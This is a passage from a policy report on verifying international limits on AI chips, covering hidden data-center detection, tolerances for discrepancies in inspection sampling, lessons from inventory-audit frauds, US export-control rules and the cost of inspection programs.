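Koopmanschap and Barten asked which part of enforcement would fail first as the limit fell: monitoring chips in known facilities, tracking newly made chips, or finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first, at a limit of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A lower limit would make monitoring more expensive but wouldn't defeat it, because monitoring works chip by chip. Tracking new chips relies on the small number of factories that can make them.

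Small data centers are hard to find because they look like other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning. One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may detect smaller sites, but a careful government might still hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

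Below about 10,000 chips, inspectors could not tell from satellite images alone whether a country had left sites off its list. A lower limit would still be useful, because any unlisted cluster that a whistleblower or customs officer found would be a violation in itself, without proof of what it had been computing. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent for exempting what is hard to detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal for that reason. A chip agreement that did the same would exempt sites of up to 10,000 chips, and five such sites could hold the example country's entire goal quantity.

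## When should a missing chip raise an alarm?

An honest country will sometimes fail to show inspectors a chip that it declared. Technicians may have replaced a broken chip, the owner may have sent it away for repair or moved it to another building, or a clerk may have typed the wrong serial number. A missing chip looks the same whatever the reason, so inspectors need to decide in advance how many discrepancies they will tolerate and what they will do about each one.

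### How often honest lists are wrong

Replacement is the best-measured cause. Avellar and Grunewald cite a rate of 0.45 percent a year, based on data from *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), which followed 1,056 GPUs at a University of Illinois supercomputing center. Staff replaced four A100s in 895 days and two H100s in 146 days. With only six replacements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1 percent a year. The count also excludes faulty hardware that staff replaced during testing, before the system opened.

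Other figures are similar or higher. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that one of 128 second-hand V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, needed replacing during a year of use, or 0.8 percent. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Those rates cover all hardware, but a server that goes back to the vendor may take its accelerators with it. If a third of the failures meant two weeks away, between 0.3 and 0.8 percent of the machines would be absent at any time. Warranty Week (2026) calculated that NVIDIA's warranty claims rose from 0.17 to 0.90 percent of product sales during 2025, though this is a share of money and a poor guide to the number of chips.

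The share of entries that are wrong when inspectors arrive also depends on how quickly operators update the list. When an operator replaces a chip, the slot stays full, but the new chip's serial number isn't on the list until the next update. If operators replace 0.45 percent of chips a year and update the list every 90 days, as the MIRI draft requires, about 0.11 percent of the entries will be wrong by the end of each period. If the list is a year old, 0.45 percent will be wrong. Recording moves late can cause as many errors. If each of the example country's chips moves once in four years and operators take a week to record each move, 0.48 percent of the entries are wrong at any time.

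Clerical error is harder to quantify. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, describe a system Google uses to diagnose broken AI servers, and mention that technicians sometimes record repairs wrongly. A server has more than 100 replaceable parts, and a repair can take several rounds of unplugging, swapping and testing, so technicians have many chances to put a chip back in a different slot or forget to scan a new one. Inspectors could also be using the wrong kind of list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that US export records add up the chips shipped to a customer and don't show how many are there now.

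Stricter tests fail more often for innocent reasons. Cui and colleagues found that servers were available 99.3 to 99.4 percent of the time, so inspectors who insisted on starting 230 randomly chosen chips would find at least one server down in about three rounds out of four. On a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators, *SIGMA* (2025) reports availability of 86.3 percent in the first month and 98.3 percent five months later. A chip can also be in its slot without the server's software detecting it, which happened ten times to the A100s in Illinois. Inspectors should record chips that are present but not working separately from missing ones, and return to test them after repair.

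### Why inspectors can't insist on a perfect sample

Suppose the example country has diverted nothing, but 0.1 percent of its entries are wrong for innocent reasons. If a single discrepancy raises an alarm, 230 checks will produce a false alarm 21 percent of the time. If 0.45 percent of the entries are wrong, that rises to 65 percent. Even at the lower error rate, an honest country inspected four times a year would face at least one false alarm in 60 percent of years.

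Industrial buyers have the same problem when they test a sample from a delivery. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, describes the usual solution. The buyer fixes the number of items to check, n, and an acceptance number, c, which is the largest number of defective items that the sample may contain if the buyer is to accept the delivery. With an acceptance number of 1, a country passes if inspectors find no discrepancies or exactly one. If a share q of the entries is wrong, the chance of passing is

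(1 − q)^n + n × q × (1 − q)^(n − 1)

Inspectors who tolerated one discrepancy without checking more chips would be much less likely to detect missing chips. If 50,000 chips were missing, 230 checks would find exactly one of them 23 percent of the time, so the detection probability would fall from 90 to 67 percent. Raising the number of checks to 388 restores the detection probability to 90 percent and cuts the false-alarm probability at the 0.1 percent error rate to about 6 percent. The table gives other plans with the same detection probability.

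| Discrepancies allowed | Checks for 90% detection of a 1% shortfall | False alarms if 0.1% of entries are wrong | False alarms if 0.45% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230 | 21% | 65% |
| 1 | 388 | 6% | 52% |
| 2 | 531 | 2% | 43% |
| 3 | 667 | 0.5% | 35% |
| 14 | 2,010 | Almost none | 4% |

For a fixed number of checks, inspectors can reduce false alarms only by missing more diversions. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the customary balance is a 5 percent chance of rejecting a good delivery and a 10 percent chance of accepting a bad one. The plan with 388 checks comes close to that balance if the records are good. If 0.45 percent of the entries are wrong, achieving the balance takes about 2,010 checks, because inspectors need a large sample to distinguish an error rate of 0.45 percent from a shortfall of 1 percent. Improving the list would be much less work. If operators cut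 the error rate to 0.02 percent, inspectors could go back to 230 checks, tolerate no missing chips, and still raise a false alarm less than 5 percent of the time.

The table assumes that inspectors draw each chip separately from the whole list. If they check several chips at each site, one mistake, such as an unscanned delivery, can produce many discrepancies. Repairs also cluster. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of Meta's clusters, describes "lemon nodes", servers that keep causing failures although ordinary health checks don't identify them. Counting causes instead of chips would be fairer, but then removing every chip from a hall would also count as one discrepancy. Inspectors should treat a group of discrepancies as one mistake only after they have confirmed where the chips are.

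### What should follow the first discrepancy

A large enough inventory will always contain discrepancies. Abe Hoffman and Martin Smith, who manage GPU fleets at NVIDIA, write in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026) that with more than 10,000 GPUs "a 0.01% failure rate is a daily guarantee". The same rate would mean 500 failures a day in the example country. If 0.1 percent of the country's entries are wrong, it has 5,000 errors, and a full count would find at least one at about 1,130 of its 4,000 sites. The first discrepancy should therefore start a procedure that both sides agreed on beforehand, even if the total is within the tolerance. If 50,000 chips are missing, 388 checks will find at least one of them 98 percent of the time and exactly one 8 percent of the time. Following up on a single discrepancy can therefore recover most of the detections that the tolerance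 would otherwise lose.

The operator would first have a few hours to explain, while all accelerators at the site stay where they are. Inspectors would then compare the explanation with records that existed before they arrived. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each maintenance ticket at ByteDance names the GPU, the type of fault and the time it occurred. But 46 percent of the tickets were for software faults, which give no reason to remove a chip, and an operator could invent tickets. The chip maker's record of receiving the broken part is better evidence. Inspectors can also compare the number of absences blamed on repairs with the normal failure rate. At a large site where about 225 replacements a year would be normal, an operator who blamed repairs for 2,000 absences would need to explain the difference.

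If the records don't settle the matter, inspectors can check more chips. ISO's *Double sampling plans by attributes with minimal sample sizes* (2017) gives a simple rule. Inspectors accept the list if the first sample has no discrepancies and reject it if there are two or more. If there is one, they draw a second sample and accept the list only if that sample has no discrepancies. In the example country, a first sample of 270 and a second of 168 would give 90 percent detection and a false-alarm rate of about 6 percent with good records. An honest country would pass at the first sample three times out of four and face an average of about 305 checks instead of 388.

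The drawback of drawing 168 more chips from the whole list is that inspectors would have to travel to about 120 sites, and a cheating government could use the time between samples to refill gaps. Inspectors would have to begin the second sample immediately, with the same short notice as the first.

Meanwhile, inspectors can check more chips at the site where they found the discrepancy. At a small site, they can check all 200. At a large one, reading 1,000 more labels would take about 33 hours at two minutes each. They would find about ten discrepancies if 1 percent of the site's chips were missing, but only about one if the site had ordinary clerical errors. Manufacturers often go further and inspect every item in a rejected batch, which would be practical for one building but not for a whole country. Even if inspectors find no more missing chips at this site, chips may still be missing from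 other sites in the country.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the final inspection report should list every discrepancy with its explanation and any corrective action, and should recommend whether to investigate further. In their scheme for mail-in checks, a chip that arrives late or shows signs of tampering leads to an investigation or an on-site audit, and enforcement follows only if the investigators confirm a violation.

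The IAEA also proceeds in steps. A "discrepancy" is a mismatch between an operator's records, a state's reports and what inspectors see, and most have innocent causes. One that involves a significant quantity of nuclear material is a possible anomaly, meaning a condition that might result from diversion. The agency can ask the state for clarification and, if the answers are inadequate, request a special inspection. Its board can report an unresolved case to the UN Security Council. In 1992, samples taken in North Korea indicated that it had extracted plutonium more often than it had declared. The IAEA requested special inspections of two sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the board reported the case to the Security Council in April, eleven months after the first inspections. A forbidden training run might take only a month, so a chip agreement would need deadlines of hours or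 days for each step.

### How false alarms weaken deterrence

False alarms make honesty less attractive. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, include them in the inspection game by supposing that an honest state loses an amount f whenever inspectors wrongly raise an alarm, which happens with probability α. As before, a state gains d from an undetected violation and loses b if inspectors catch it. Honesty now has an expected value of −f × α instead of zero, and cheating is worse than honesty only if the detection probability satisfies

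p > (d + f × α)/(b + d)

If a state would gain four times as much from cheating as it would lose by being caught, inspectors need a detection probability above 80 percent to deter cheating when there are no false alarms. If a false alarm harms an honest state half as much as detection harms a cheating one, a false-alarm rate of 65 percent raises the required detection probability to 86 percent, while a rate of 6 percent raises it only to 81 percent. In Avenhaus and Okada's solution, the inspectorate announces its test in advance and allows only as many false alarms as it needs to make cheating no more attractive than honesty, because false alarms hurt both sides.

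The model assumes that a false alarm harms a state less than being caught does. If inspectors publicly accused a country over its first empty slot, the harm might be nearly equal, and the required detection probability in the example with 65 percent false alarms would rise to 93 percent. A discreet procedure for explaining discrepancies therefore helps deterrence as well as diplomacy.

For inspections that continue indefinitely, Avenhaus and Okada show that the inspectorate can judge a test by its average run lengths, the average number of rounds before an alarm when the state is honest and when it cheats. With four rounds a year and 0.1 percent of entries wrong, a rule that allows no discrepancies in 230 checks would raise a false alarm about every 15 months, and a rule that allows one discrepancy in 388 checks would do so about every four years. If 50,000 chips were missing, either rule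 would raise an alarm after 1.1 rounds on average.

### Small thefts and running totals

A government that knows the acceptance number can try to stay within it. If the example country took 5,000 chips and kept otherwise perfect records, it would have a 94 percent chance of passing a round of 388 checks with one allowed discrepancy, the same as an honest country with a 0.1 percent error rate. If it took another 5,000 every quarter, the missing chips would add up, and its chance of passing every round would fall to 12 percent after five rounds and below 1 percent after seven.

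The country would do better to remove each batch from the list before the next round. If it reported 5,000 healthy chips as broken every quarter, it could collect 50,000 in two and a half years, and sampling the remaining list would reveal nothing. Including chips that really broke, at the Illinois rate, it would report a failure rate of about 0.85 percent a year. That is still consistent with the six Illinois replacements, so the failure rate alone might not expose the false reports.

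For this reason, it is important that the MIRI draft counts a broken chip as working until the owner destroys it under supervision. An agreement could also let owners return broken chips to the maker instead, if the maker confirmed each arrival to the inspectors. It should also limit the total number of chips a country can write off or lose without such proof, counted from the start of the agreement. In the example country, a limit of 5,000 would be a tenth of the goal quantity. If the country exceeded the limit, it would have to produce the chips or accept full counts at the sites that reported the losses, however plausible each explanation was.

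Inspectors can also keep a running total of the discrepancies in their samples. After three years of quarterly rounds with 388 checks each, they would have made 4,656 checks and would expect about five discrepancies in an honest country with 0.1 percent errors. If 10,000 chips had also been missing throughout, they would expect 14. If they raised an alarm at ten or more, they would detect that shortfall 89 percent of the time and falsely accuse the honest country 2 percent of the time. Judging each round separately, with one discrepancy allowed, would give the honest country about an even chance of at least one false alarm over the same period. But the running total is slow to reveal a shortfall, so inspectors would need both rules, the single-round rule for large, sudden diversions and the running total for small, lasting ones.

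Gradual theft has less effect on the timing of visits. In von Stengel's model, a state can violate an agreement several times, with a different reward for each success, such as the last theft that completes the material for a bomb. The inspectorate's best schedule of visits does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, so inspectors can follow it without knowing that number. But the model assumes that a visit never produces a false alarm, so it can't be used to decide how many discrepancies to tolerate.

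The remaining weakness is the assumed error rate. If inspectors based each country's tolerance on its past errors, a government that planned to cheat would benefit from keeping bad records. The agreement should instead set one error rate for all countries. A country that exceeded it would have to correct its list by a deadline and pay for the extra checks in the meantime, even if inspectors had no reason to suspect diversion.

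## What can be learned from auditors who count a company's stock?

Accountants had been checking companies' own stock lists for decades before the IAEA made its first field inspection. A company does not count unsold goods as a cost, so inventing stock raises its apparent profit. Journal of Accountancy's *Ghost Goods* (2001) reports that a 1999 study found misstated asset values in nearly half of all cases of fraudulent accounts, and that most of those involved overstated inventories.

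### Why auditors go to look

Until the late 1930s, American auditors could approve a company's accounts without seeing its goods. A fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins ended this practice. According to a summary of the evidence that the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent its members, the company's balance sheet for the end of 1937 listed $44 million of inventories, of which about $10 million did not exist. The president, who called himself F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica. He, the assistant treasurer and the head of the stock department were allegedly brothers using assumed names, and a fourth brother helped from outside the company.

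Managers at McKesson & Robbins recorded purchases of crude drugs from five Canadian dummy suppliers, which supposedly stored the drugs until someone bought them. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, compared the recorded prices with invoices and trade journals, collected certificates signed by company officers, and received forged letters from the suppliers confirming the quantities. Baxter (1999), in *McKesson & Robbins*, recounts that the 1937 audit took 21,000 hours, but that the auditors had agreed when they took on the client in 1924 not to examine its stock physically. When the news broke, a Price Waterhouse employee called the crude drug department "the best-run department in the business", according to Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*. Time's *Drug Mystery* describes how the company's own treasurer and directors uncovered the fraud.

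Almost any physical check would have found the fraud. The fictitious drugs made up 23 percent of the inventory by value, so ten items drawn in proportion to value, a method auditors now use widely, would have had a 92 percent chance of including at least one fictitious drug, which the company could not have shown to the auditors.

The auditing profession made attendance at stock counts standard practice in 1939. The current US rule is *AS 2510*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. An auditor who approves accounts without observing the inventory has to justify doing so. Testing the records alone is never enough, so the auditor must always make or watch some physical counts. These requirements are among the oldest in the PCAOB's rulebook, and its staff have been preparing a proposal to update them for companies and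 auditors that use more technology.

### How a count works

The company does most of the counting. Management ordinarily organizes a physical count at least once a year, according to *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence*, the UK Financial Reporting Council's version of the international standard ISA 501. Under the same standard, the auditor attends the count, inspects the goods, watches whether employees follow the counting instructions, and counts some items again.

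An agreement on chips could divide the labor in the same way, with operators' staff counting every chip and inspectors attending a random selection of the counts and repeating part of each. If reading a label takes two minutes, counting all 5,000,000 chips in the example country would take staff about 167,000 hours. A small site would need under seven hours and a large one nearly 1,700. AS 2510 also lets a company count only a statistical sample of its own stock, if the auditor is satisfied that the sampling plan is valid and that employees have applied it properly.

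According to the FRC text, auditors test the count sheets in two directions. They pick entries from the sheets and look for the goods, which reveals missing items. They also pick goods from the shelves and look for them on the sheets, which reveals items the company left off. The 230 draws in the example country go only from the list to the floor. To sample in the other direction, inspectors would walk through the building to check that the floor plan includes every room, draw rack positions at random from the plan, and read the serial number of whatever they found there. If 5 percent of the chips in a hall were unlisted, 50 readings would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one of them, and would take less than two hours. The readings could also expose a server borrowed from another site, because its serial number would be on that site's list.

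Sampling from the floor still covers only the buildings that inspectors enter. According to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, an auditor can look for unrecorded sales by sampling shipping documents, which should include those sales. An inspectorate looking for undeclared chips would similarly have to start from the chip makers' shipping records.

Goods that move during a count can be counted twice. Under *ISA 501*, auditors consider how the company controls movement between areas and how it handles deliveries around the cut-off date, the date to which the stock figure refers. An auditor can take the last shipping notes before the cut-off and the first ones after it, and check that each load appears in the accounts only once. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes a company that used fictitious transfer papers to record shipments between its plants as stock at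 both. The company also reported three times as much off-site stock as its warehouses could hold, which measuring the buildings could have revealed. Data-center inspectors could likewise match a sample of chip departures with arrivals.

Companies often keep chips in data centers that belong to someone else. For stock held by outsiders, AS 2510 calls for written confirmation from the custodian. If the stock is a significant part of the company's assets, the auditor must do more, for example by obtaining an accountant's report on the custodian's controls or watching a count there. A count isn't required, although the forged Canadian letters show that a confirmation may be unreliable. A government could dictate the letters of both the owner and the host, so inspectors should visit hosted chips on the same terms as any others.

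The Journal of Accountancy lists several ways to cheat an auditor who attends a stock count. Employees follow the auditor to see which items are test-counted, then add fictitious stock to the others. They stack empty boxes, much like the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case. Some employees have altered the auditor's papers after hours. Inspectors can guard against these tricks by collecting signed count sheets before they choose what to check, opening boxes, and never leaving their notes in the building.

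### Four stores at Phar-Mor

In an ordinary stock count, the company knows in advance where the auditor will be. Phar-Mor, an American chain of discount drugstores, used this knowledge to hide losses that eventually reached about half a billion dollars. The television documentary *How to Steal $500 Million* (Gilmore, Judge and Solman, 1994) describes how Phar-Mor's executives spread one $12 million loss across 129 stores by raising the recorded value of each store's stock by about $93,000.

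The auditing firm, Coopers & Lybrand, observed counts at only four stores and told Phar-Mor months in advance which ones they would be. According to the Journal of Accountancy, executives fully stocked those four and put the fake stock on the books of the others, which numbered 296 by the end. The auditors never discovered the fraud, which cost their firm more than $300 million in civil judgments. The fraud came to light after a travel agent showed an investor a $75,000 check received from Phar-Mor for the expenses of a basketball league founded by the company's president.

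The auditors could have caught the fraud by visiting a randomly chosen store unannounced. Because 296 of the 300 stores had false stock, one random pick would have had about a 99 percent chance of landing on such a store. Four visits would have been more than enough only because the executives had spread the fraud across the chain instead of concentrating it in a few stores.

Counting alone would also have missed part of the fraud. Gilmore and colleagues give the example of a six-pack of Coke that Phar-Mor sold for $1.98 but valued at $2.30 in its accounts. An auditor would have found the right number of cans, but would have had to compare the price with genuine invoices to notice that it was inflated, and Phar-Mor also issued fake invoices. An agreement that limits computing power has the same problem if an operator declares slow chips as fast ones.

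### Tolerable error

Under AS 2315, auditors first set a tolerable misstatement, the largest error in an account that would still leave the company's financial statements broadly right. They do not try to find every mistake. The tolerable misstatement plays the same role as the goal quantity in a chip inspection, and ISA 530, the international standard on sampling, uses the same concept.

Auditors project the errors in a sample onto the whole account and compare the result with the tolerable amount, allowing for the chance that the sample understates the errors. One missing chip in 388 checks would project to about 12,900 missing chips in the example country, far below the goal quantity of 50,000. But if 50,000 chips were missing, 10 percent of such samples would contain one missing chip or none, so the projection alone cannot rule out a gap that large.

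Three details of AS 2315 would be useful to data-center inspectors. The first is that auditors examine every item in which an error could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement. Each of the example country's 50 large sites holds the entire goal quantity, so an auditor would visit all of them in every round and sample only the medium and small sites. Visiting all 50 takes only five more visits than the 45 needed for a 90 percent chance of finding a single emptied large site.

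The standard also requires auditors to leave a margin for whatever they do not sample. Suppose an agreement exempted 31 small sites holding about 6,250 chips in total. A country could take all of those without risk and would need only 43,750 from the other sites to reach its goal of 50,000. Inspectors would have to make 262 checks instead of 230 to keep a 90 percent chance of detection.

An auditor who can't examine a sampled item has to ask whether treating it as an error would change the audit's conclusion. If it would, the auditor looks for other evidence and considers what the obstruction implies about the managers' honesty. Inspectors could treat a server behind a locked door as missing until the operator opens the door.

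### Relying on the company's own controls

Companies have internal controls against theft and error, such as regular recounts and rules that keep the person who orders goods from also recording their arrival. Auditors test these controls and check fewer items if they seem to work. AS 2315 expresses the trade-off as a product of risks:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk the auditor accepts of missing an intolerable error. IR is the chance that such an error would arise without controls, CR the chance that the controls would miss it, and AP the chance that the auditor's other tests would miss it. TD is the highest acceptable chance that the sample would miss it. The table assumes that AR is 5 percent, that an error is certain to arise without controls, and that the auditor has no other tests.

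| Chance that the controls miss the error | Risk the sample may carry | Checks needed for a 1 percent shortfall in the example country |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 299 |
| 50% | 10% | 230 |
| 30% | 17% | 179 |
| 10% | 50% | 69 |

An auditor who trusts the controls most can therefore make less than a quarter as many checks. If the auditor's other tests are also good, the formula may call for no sample, although AS 2510 would still require some physical counts.

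This saving would be unsafe between rival states. Controls depend on employees checking one another, and they fail when the people in charge conspire. McKesson & Robbins' controller testified that the fraud would have been impossible without collusion between the president, the assistant treasurer, the head of the stock department and someone outside. A government that wanted to divert chips could order every operator in the country to cooperate. If inspectors had cut their sample to 69 because the operators' controls looked excellent, their chance of detecting the diversion would be 50 percent instead of 95 percent. The formula also multiplies the risks as if they were independent, but a government that falsified the declared list could falsify the recount reports too.

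Inspectors should therefore assume that operators' controls would miss every diversion by the state. They could give some credit to their own seals and cameras, since the operator doesn't run them. Operators' controls are still worth having because they reduce honest errors and make it harder for a dishonest employee or company to steal chips without the government's help.

Auditors' sample sizes also depend on having other evidence. In an example from AS 2315, finding no errors in a sample of 60 items is enough to rule out an error rate above 5 percent at about 95 percent confidence. In the example country, 60 checks would detect a 1 percent shortfall only 45 percent of the time. A footnote cautions auditors against borrowing risk levels from other fields, because an audit combines many related tests. The same caution applies to inspectors who borrow risk levels from audits.

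### Chips pledged as collateral

Lenders have their own reasons to verify stock. MiniScribe, a disk-drive maker, discovered in 1987 that it had less inventory than its books showed. Its executives inflated the count and hid the false figures from the auditors, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. A London bank that relied on the accounts lent the company $90 million and lost $30 million.

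Companies now borrow billions of dollars against AI chips. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal in which another company buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX. Some lenders worry that the chips could end up in orbit, where nobody could repossess them, and that the lease may contain no written promise to keep them on Earth. *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (Reuters, 2026) describes a debate among banks about how much the chips are worth.

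Lenders appear to depend mainly on contracts and reports. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a law firm's briefing, emphasizes income from customers and live monitoring of performance, and treats a claim on the hardware as "belt and braces", an extra safeguard. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), for loans of up to $3.1 billion to a company that rents out AI chips, includes standard forms for operating and installation reports and refers to an approved technical advisor. A lender can rely on reports because a borrower that sold the chips would soon lose the rent that pays the loan, which would alert the lender. A treaty inspectorate would get no such warning, because a state could divert 50,000 chips and keep sending perfect reports.

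### Where the comparison breaks down

Companies pay their own auditors, and this has repeatedly weakened the auditors' checks. McKesson & Robbins' auditors agreed not to examine the stock and, at the request of the company's president, dropped the idea of writing to customers to confirm their debts. According to Gilmore and colleagues, Coopers & Lybrand won the Phar-Mor account with a very low bid and wanted to limit its costs. Inspectors would face the same pressure if an inspected government paid for visits one by one or could bargain over which checks to leave out.

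Auditors also have a more limited task than treaty inspectors. They check whether a company's accounts are fair, and a lawyer for Coopers & Lybrand told the documentary that an accountant is "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound". Treaty inspectors have to plan for deliberate deception by an operator with far greater resources. Four brothers forged invoices, shipping papers, bank statements and a credit report well enough to satisfy a leading accounting firm for years, and a government could issue genuine documents with false contents.

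Deterrence also works differently for governments. Phar-Mor's finance chief was sentenced to 33 months in prison and its president went to jail for five years, but no court could imprison a government. Inspectors could, however, adopt another practice from auditing. An auditor who has not seen enough can withhold a clean opinion without proving fraud, and investors will notice. If a state closed a fifth of its sites to visitors, the inspectors could certify the rest and state publicly that they had no basis for an opinion on the million chips at the closed sites.

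## Who could carry out the inspections, and at what cost?

The US system of end-use checks is the closest thing to a working chip inspectorate. BIS officials, or people acting for them, visit foreign buyers to see whether exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. CNAS counted about 1,000 checks in 2021, covering every kind of controlled goods. About a tenth took place before BIS granted a license, to find out whether the buyer was genuine, and the rest took place after delivery. Under CNAS's sampling rule, the world's current stock of AI chips would require about 9,300 checks a year.

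BIS has little money for more inspections. CNAS's figures imply a budget of a little over $200 million in 2023. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, according to Avellar and Grunewald, who expect BIS to remain short of resources even if it gets the full amount.

BIS also receives inventories from some foreign data centers. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, which BIS issued in 2024, allows operators that BIS has vetted to import chips without a separate license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country must also assure the US government that the technology will be "safe and secure". Under conditions BIS set in January 2025, operators had to account for the chips at each facility every February 1 and August 1, including any lost, damaged, moved or resold. They also had to cooperate when BIS audited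 their records and buildings.

These reports are the closest existing equivalent to a declared inventory. But the conditions required only the quantities and types of chips, so an inspector who wanted to pick a chip at random would also need the operator's own log of serial numbers. The conditions came with the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which the US government removed in November 2026. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the duty to keep inventory logs and report twice a year comes from the 2024 rule, so the reports may outlast the audit conditions.

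### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends US controls from where chips are to who uses them. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 H100s reach that threshold.

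Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips for companies with American parents are exempt if the required reports are filed. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Under its text, the rule takes effect on publication, which Morrison Foerster dates to November 19. The 90-day period is for data centers that were already serving customers the rule covers and now need a license to continue. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) instead reported that the rule takes effect in 90 days, and CyberScoop applied the 90 days to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales.

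According to its summary, the rule requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who owns their customers. The companies doing this document check profit from the sale. An inventory check couldn't test compliance with the new limit either, because every declared chip could be in its rack while a forbidden customer uses it.

Sellers make some site visits themselves, and NVIDIA plans to continue checking customers' sites. Under current US law, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, NVIDIA and server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their chips unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. They must inquire when they see warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. A site visit can therefore give a seller knowledge that makes it liable, and the seller may also lose the customer. In the Super Micro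 case, prosecutors allege that people connected with the manufacturer helped stage the company's own audit. An inspectorate could use sellers' visits for leads, but shouldn't make fewer checks because of them.

### What a US sampling program would cost

CNAS estimated the yearly cost of its mail-in checks.

| Part | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Three people in a central office and one in each of 30 trade offices, at $300,000 each | $9.9 million |
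| Spare chips | 100 chips at $40,000 each, spread over five years | $0.8 million |
| Cameras and scanners | Two sets per office at $10,000 a set, spread over five years | $0.12 million |
| Checks | 500 a year at $200 each | $0.1 million |
| Total | | $10.92 million |

Staff account for nine tenths of the total cost, so extra checks add little until the offices reach capacity. The program would cost $11.82 million at 5,000 checks a year and about $12.7 million at the 9,300 that today's stock would require. CNAS estimates $10 million to $12 million for a program able to make 30,000 checks a year, but that budget covers the capacity and only some of the checks themselves. Making all 30,000 checks at $200 each would bring the total to about $16.8 million.

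The costs the estimate lists for a check (shipping the chip, shipping a replacement and staff time) add up to $150, not $200. The estimate also has no line for building the registry, which CNAS expected to be the main expense of a smaller pilot costing under $1 million. BIS's most recent program gives the staffing figure some support. It had a budget of $37.6 million for 114 new positions, and at that rate 33 people would cost about $10.9 million.

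For comparison, Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network for remote location checks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both programs are cheap because nobody has to travel.

### Inspector-days in the example country

Baker compared chip inspections with the work of the IAEA, which made 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. He cited estimates that the world has 100 to 1,000 large data centers, most of which presumably lack cutting-edge AI chips, and concluded that the number of chip inspections could stay near the IAEA's. The IAEA makes a full inventory once a year at most of the 700 facilities under its safeguards. At a large plant, this can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, or as many as 140 inspector-days.

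Baker's comparison leaves out small sites, which make up seven eighths of the example country's list. Four assumptions give a rough estimate that includes them:

- Each round consists of 230 chips drawn from the whole list, which takes inspectors to 153 sites on average.
- Two inspectors go to each site and spend two days each on travel, entry and paperwork, or four inspector-days per visit.
- Checking a chip takes one inspector half an hour.
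- Each inspector spends about 46 days a year in the field. This comes from dividing the IAEA's 13,000 field days in 2014 by its 280 active inspectors in 2021.

A round then takes 612 inspector-days for the visits and 14 for the checks. The costs in the table are based on $300,000 a year for each inspector, an equal number of support staff at the same cost, and $2,000 in travel per inspector per visit.

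| Plan | Visits per year | Inspector-days per year | Inspectors | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 checks every six months | 306 | 1,250 | 27 | $17 million |
| 230 checks every month | 1,836 | 7,500 | 162 | $105 million |
| 39,000 checks every month | 39,200 | 186,000 | 4,000 | $2.6 billion |

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the country's chips would be worth about $156 billion, so the first plan would cost about 0.01 percent of their value each year. The second plan would have a 90 percent chance of catching a month-long diversion and would still need fewer inspectors than the IAEA has. The third plan would detect within a month that 390 chips were missing, which is enough chips to break the MIRI draft's limit on training, but it would need about 14 times as many inspectors as the IAEA has. Inspections become unaffordable when the goal quantity is small, regardless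 of any savings on travel or salaries.

The weakest assumption is the 46 days, because IAEA inspectors work all over the world and have other duties. A staff of nine could carry out the first plan if the inspectors lived in the country and spent 150 days a year in the field. Operators would find a resident team's visits harder to predict, but the host government could follow the team more easily.

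### Who would make the visits

A national agency such as BIS already has staff and legal powers, but it needs the host government's consent to inspect abroad. CNAS recommended that the United States encourage nine governments, including those of Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, to run their own checks, with BIS helping to train their officers. That might work against smugglers whom the host government also wants to catch, but under an agreement between states, each government would be checking itself. A rival would also not regard BIS as neutral. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule.

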